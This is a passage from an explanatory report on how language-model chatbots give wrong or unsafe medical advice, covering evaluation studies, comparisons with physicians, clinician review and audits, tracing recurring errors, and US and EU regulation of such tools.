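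A wrong recommendation can have several causes. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving it more slowly, with protective medicines. It may have learned this from text about milder reactions, where the advice can be reasonable, or given too much weight to her wishes, and nobody can tell which from the answer alone.

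Wu and colleagues used cases that were puzzling enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, and they warn against reading their figures as rates of harm in real care. Klaus and MacCarthy therefore go further than the evidence when they write that GPT-5.5 gives potentially dangerous health answers almost one time in ten. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. But it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80, compared with 0.78), so faulty grading is unlikely to explain most of the errors.

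### Patients' questions and public chatbots

Draelos and colleagues tested four public chatbots on shorter, more ordinary questions in late 2024. They collected 222 requests for advice, most from common web searches. Physicians judged whether each answer was acceptable without knowing which chatbot had written it.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
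| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

Some of the unsafe answers contained false claims, such as Gemini's claim that a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk from the affected breast, although this can transmit a fatal infection. Other answers gave advice that is right for most people but wrong for some. Several chatbots recommended water for a child without asking the child's age, and water can kill a young infant. Failing to ask about the patient was the most common problem, and cleaner training text would not necessarily fix it.

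Only one physician judged each answer, and the chatbot versions tested are now two years old. Draelos and colleagues calculate that if even 5% of answers were unsafe, chatbots would give more than two million unsafe answers a month, but this assumes that everyday health questions are as risky as the ones they chose. But chatbots now have far more users. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people a week who use ChatGPT for advice on health and wellness.

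In 2026, newspapers including the Irish Times reported that a fifth of chatbot answers were "highly problematic" (Houston, 2026, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*). The figure is from a *BMJ Open* audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, which used questions designed to push the chatbots towards misinformation. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) gives the exact share as 19.6%, or 49 of 250 answers. According to BMJ Group, 40 of the 49 came from open-ended questions, and far fewer came from questions with a fixed set of answers. This is further evidence that multiple-choice tests can make a model look safer than it is.

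More recent tests on narrower subjects had better results. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) gave four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination in March 2026, and the chatbots answered 86% to 98% correctly. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained something inaccurate or misleading, but the researchers considered none potentially harmful. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity.

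Anyone can also build a custom medical chatbot on top of ChatGPT and offer it in OpenAI's store. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 of these in January 2026, including 690 by the same author. They tested 1,500, and 25% to 30% scored low on factual accuracy. The correlation between a chatbot's accuracy and its number of conversations was close to zero.

However, software scored the answers, and each chatbot answered only one clinical scenario from an exam, five times over, so a low score might reflect trouble with that scenario. The chatbots also run on OpenAI's models, so a myth learned by one of these models could appear in thousands of custom chatbots at once, regardless of their names and descriptions.

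A model that is safe in one language can also be unreliable in another. *HealMed* (2026) describes a test that used the same 1,000 medical items in nine languages, prepared with help from 23 physicians and other medical experts. On fixed-answer questions, the average accuracy of 14 models was about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai than in English, 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu. The strongest commercial models lost little accuracy, while three models built for medicine lost 14 to 21 points across the languages with less available text.

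In open-ended answers, wrong medical terms were the most common problem in Swahili and Zulu, and many answers were hard to understand or partly in the wrong language. This looks more like weak command of the language than medical error inherited from the training data. For a clinic with Zulu-speaking patients, the remedy is to test the system in Zulu with expert translations, since machine translation alone changed the Zulu scores by nearly 6 points on average.

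Users now get fewer reminders that an answer may be wrong. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 health questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022, a figure based on a single model, to 0.97% in 2025. Over the whole period, only 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions included a disclaimer.

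For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Those average about 10%, mostly because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave many disclaimers. The decline for text is clearer. However, a disclaimer doesn't correct a false claim, and the researchers didn't count "ask your doctor" as a disclaimer, although it may be more useful to a patient than "I am an AI".

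### Comparisons with physicians

The best current systems can outperform physicians at diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

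These differences are large, and the task is closer to medical practice than an exam is, because the system has to decide what to ask. In practice, a generalist would refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist, so 36% underestimates how often the health system as a whole finds the answer. The result also doesn't conflict with NOHARM, because a system can identify a disease correctly and then leave out an urgent follow-up, or repeat a myth about diet that would not come up in any diagnostic case.

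Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps physicians give better advice. Each of the 101 physicians wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. But the physicians with AI scored below the strongest models working alone, partly because they left out many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations. In cases where they used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it.

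If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's plans alone. The scoring may favour AI somewhat, because the physicians' ratings are based on possible actions that language models suggested, and a busy doctor may not write down every routine step. The trial measured written plans, not patient outcomes.

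Results can differ sharply between products. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, erred on the side of caution. They cite an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
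| Multiple-choice exam | Whether a model recognises the right answer | Whether it repeats myths or omits warnings |
| Simulated diagnosis (Microsoft AI) | Whether a system can gather information and find the disease | Whether its treatment advice is safe |
| Rated advice (NOHARM) | Which dangerous actions it recommends and which necessary ones it omits | How often real patients come to harm |
| Common patient questions (Draelos and colleagues) | How it handles short questions with missing details | Whether a longer conversation would fix the problem |
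| Misleading questions (*BMJ Open* audit) | Whether it gives in to pressure | How often it errs in everyday use |
| Randomised trial with physicians | Whether access to AI improves their plans | Whether patients recover better |

### Who reviews which answers

Wu and colleagues argue that having clinicians review every output of a busy system is neither scalable nor mentally sustainable, so a hospital has to decide where review matters most. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed one approach, which is to judge such systems by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

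The patient's own doctor should approve a model's treatment recommendation before anyone acts on it, and a pharmacist could check the model's messages about doses. A clinician who uses a model's summary of a patient's record can compare the key facts with the record. A quality team could read a weekly sample of the general information the model gives about common conditions.

Reviewers may trust the system too much, particularly if it is usually right. After 200 good summaries, a doctor may only skim the next one and miss that it recommends cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus. Omissions are even easier to overlook, because an incomplete answer can look complete. For important decisions, the doctor could write a short plan before reading the model's answer and then compare the two. This takes time, but it would also reveal good recommendations that the doctor had not considered.

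A hospital can measure over-reliance by planting known errors in drafts and removing any that the reviewer misses before they reach a patient. Then

estimated errors missed = real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught − real errors caught

Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60%, and also catches 90 real ones. There were probably about 150 real errors, so the reviewer missed about 60. This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, so the planted errors should include subtle mistakes and missing warnings.

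### Tracing and correcting a recurring error

In the bromide case, doctors never saw the conversation, so they could only guess what ChatGPT had answered. A hospital can avoid this by logging each question and answer, the versions of the model and its instructions, the retrieved passages, any warnings from automated checks and the clinician's changes. The logs contain sensitive patient information, so the hospital has to limit who can read them.

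Staff and patients need a simple way to report bad answers, including those a clinician caught in time. Reports alone will miss many errors. Draelos and colleagues point out that after a disaster, hardly anyone is likely to look through the patient's chat history. Regularly searching the logs for known myths and outdated thresholds could find some unreported cases.

If three doctors report that the system advises against treating hepatitis B patients who qualify under the new guideline, an investigator can repeat the question from the log, changing one thing at a time.

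| Result | Likely origin | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The error disappears without retrieval | A retrieved page | Remove the old guideline from the search index |
| It disappears without one sentence in the note | The patient's record | Correct the record and any copies |
| It disappears when the question is neutral | The wording of the question | Train the model to challenge false premises |
| It varies from one answer to the next | Invention | Add a reliable source or have the system withhold the answer |
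| It stays the same throughout | Training text | Add a rule or current guideline, fine-tune the model and inform the developer |

These results can suggest where an error came from but cannot prove it, and an error can have more than one origin. A model might have learned the old threshold in training and also find it on a retrieved page, so removing the page would not be enough. After the correction, the investigator should rerun the full targeted test, because fixing one claim can affect others. The hospital should also use the logs to find patients who may already have received the wrong advice.

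If the error could cause serious harm, the hospital shouldn't wait for an explanation before acting. It can block the affected type of question, switch the system off, or return to an earlier version, though that version may bring back errors that an update had fixed. Staff therefore need a way to work without the system. It also helps to agree in advance on what would trigger a withdrawal, such as a single severe error that returns after a correction, because a department that depends on a tool will be reluctant to give it up.

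### Legal duties in the United States and the European Union

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
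3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance that it revised in 2026, which two of its officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), present in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. To meet the third condition, software must inform the professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the new version no longer lists urgent decisions as an explicit exclusion under this condition. However, the guidance's examples still treat software for urgent decisions as a device.

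The FDA may also choose not to enforce the device rules for some tools. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis. A health professional must be involved, and the diagnosis must rest on "well-understood and accepted sources".

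Language models don't fit these rules well. A model that answers from what it learned in training can't show the professional which documents led to the answer, and a citation it adds afterwards may not be what the answer was based on. Review is easier when the model retrieves current guidelines and its answer follows them.

The exemption doesn't cover software for patients, because patients are not health professionals. But the device rules apply only to products intended for medical purposes, so a general chatbot may fall outside them, particularly if its terms rule out diagnosis and treatment, as OpenAI's do.

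These rules may change. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on risk assessment, pre-release testing and later monitoring for devices that use generative AI. The paper creates no new duties. The agency has received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Vaidya (2026) reports on one dispute in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Groups representing health care providers want developers to be held responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That argument is strong for errors inherited from training data, because a hospital usually can't inspect the training corpus. But the hospital is better placed to catch errors that come from its own notes.

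The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include AI for sorting emergency patients by urgency and most AI that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Developers must also build in logging and enable people to oversee the system, override it and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Hospitals will have to assign competent people to this oversight and keep logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

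Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and the later one is for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU's medical device rules already require manufacturers of such devices to report serious incidents.

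A company that builds a medical tool on another developer's model may struggle to comply with Article 10 because it can't check the pretraining corpus for errors. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary can show which kinds of sources a developer used, but not whether those sources contained a particular false claim.
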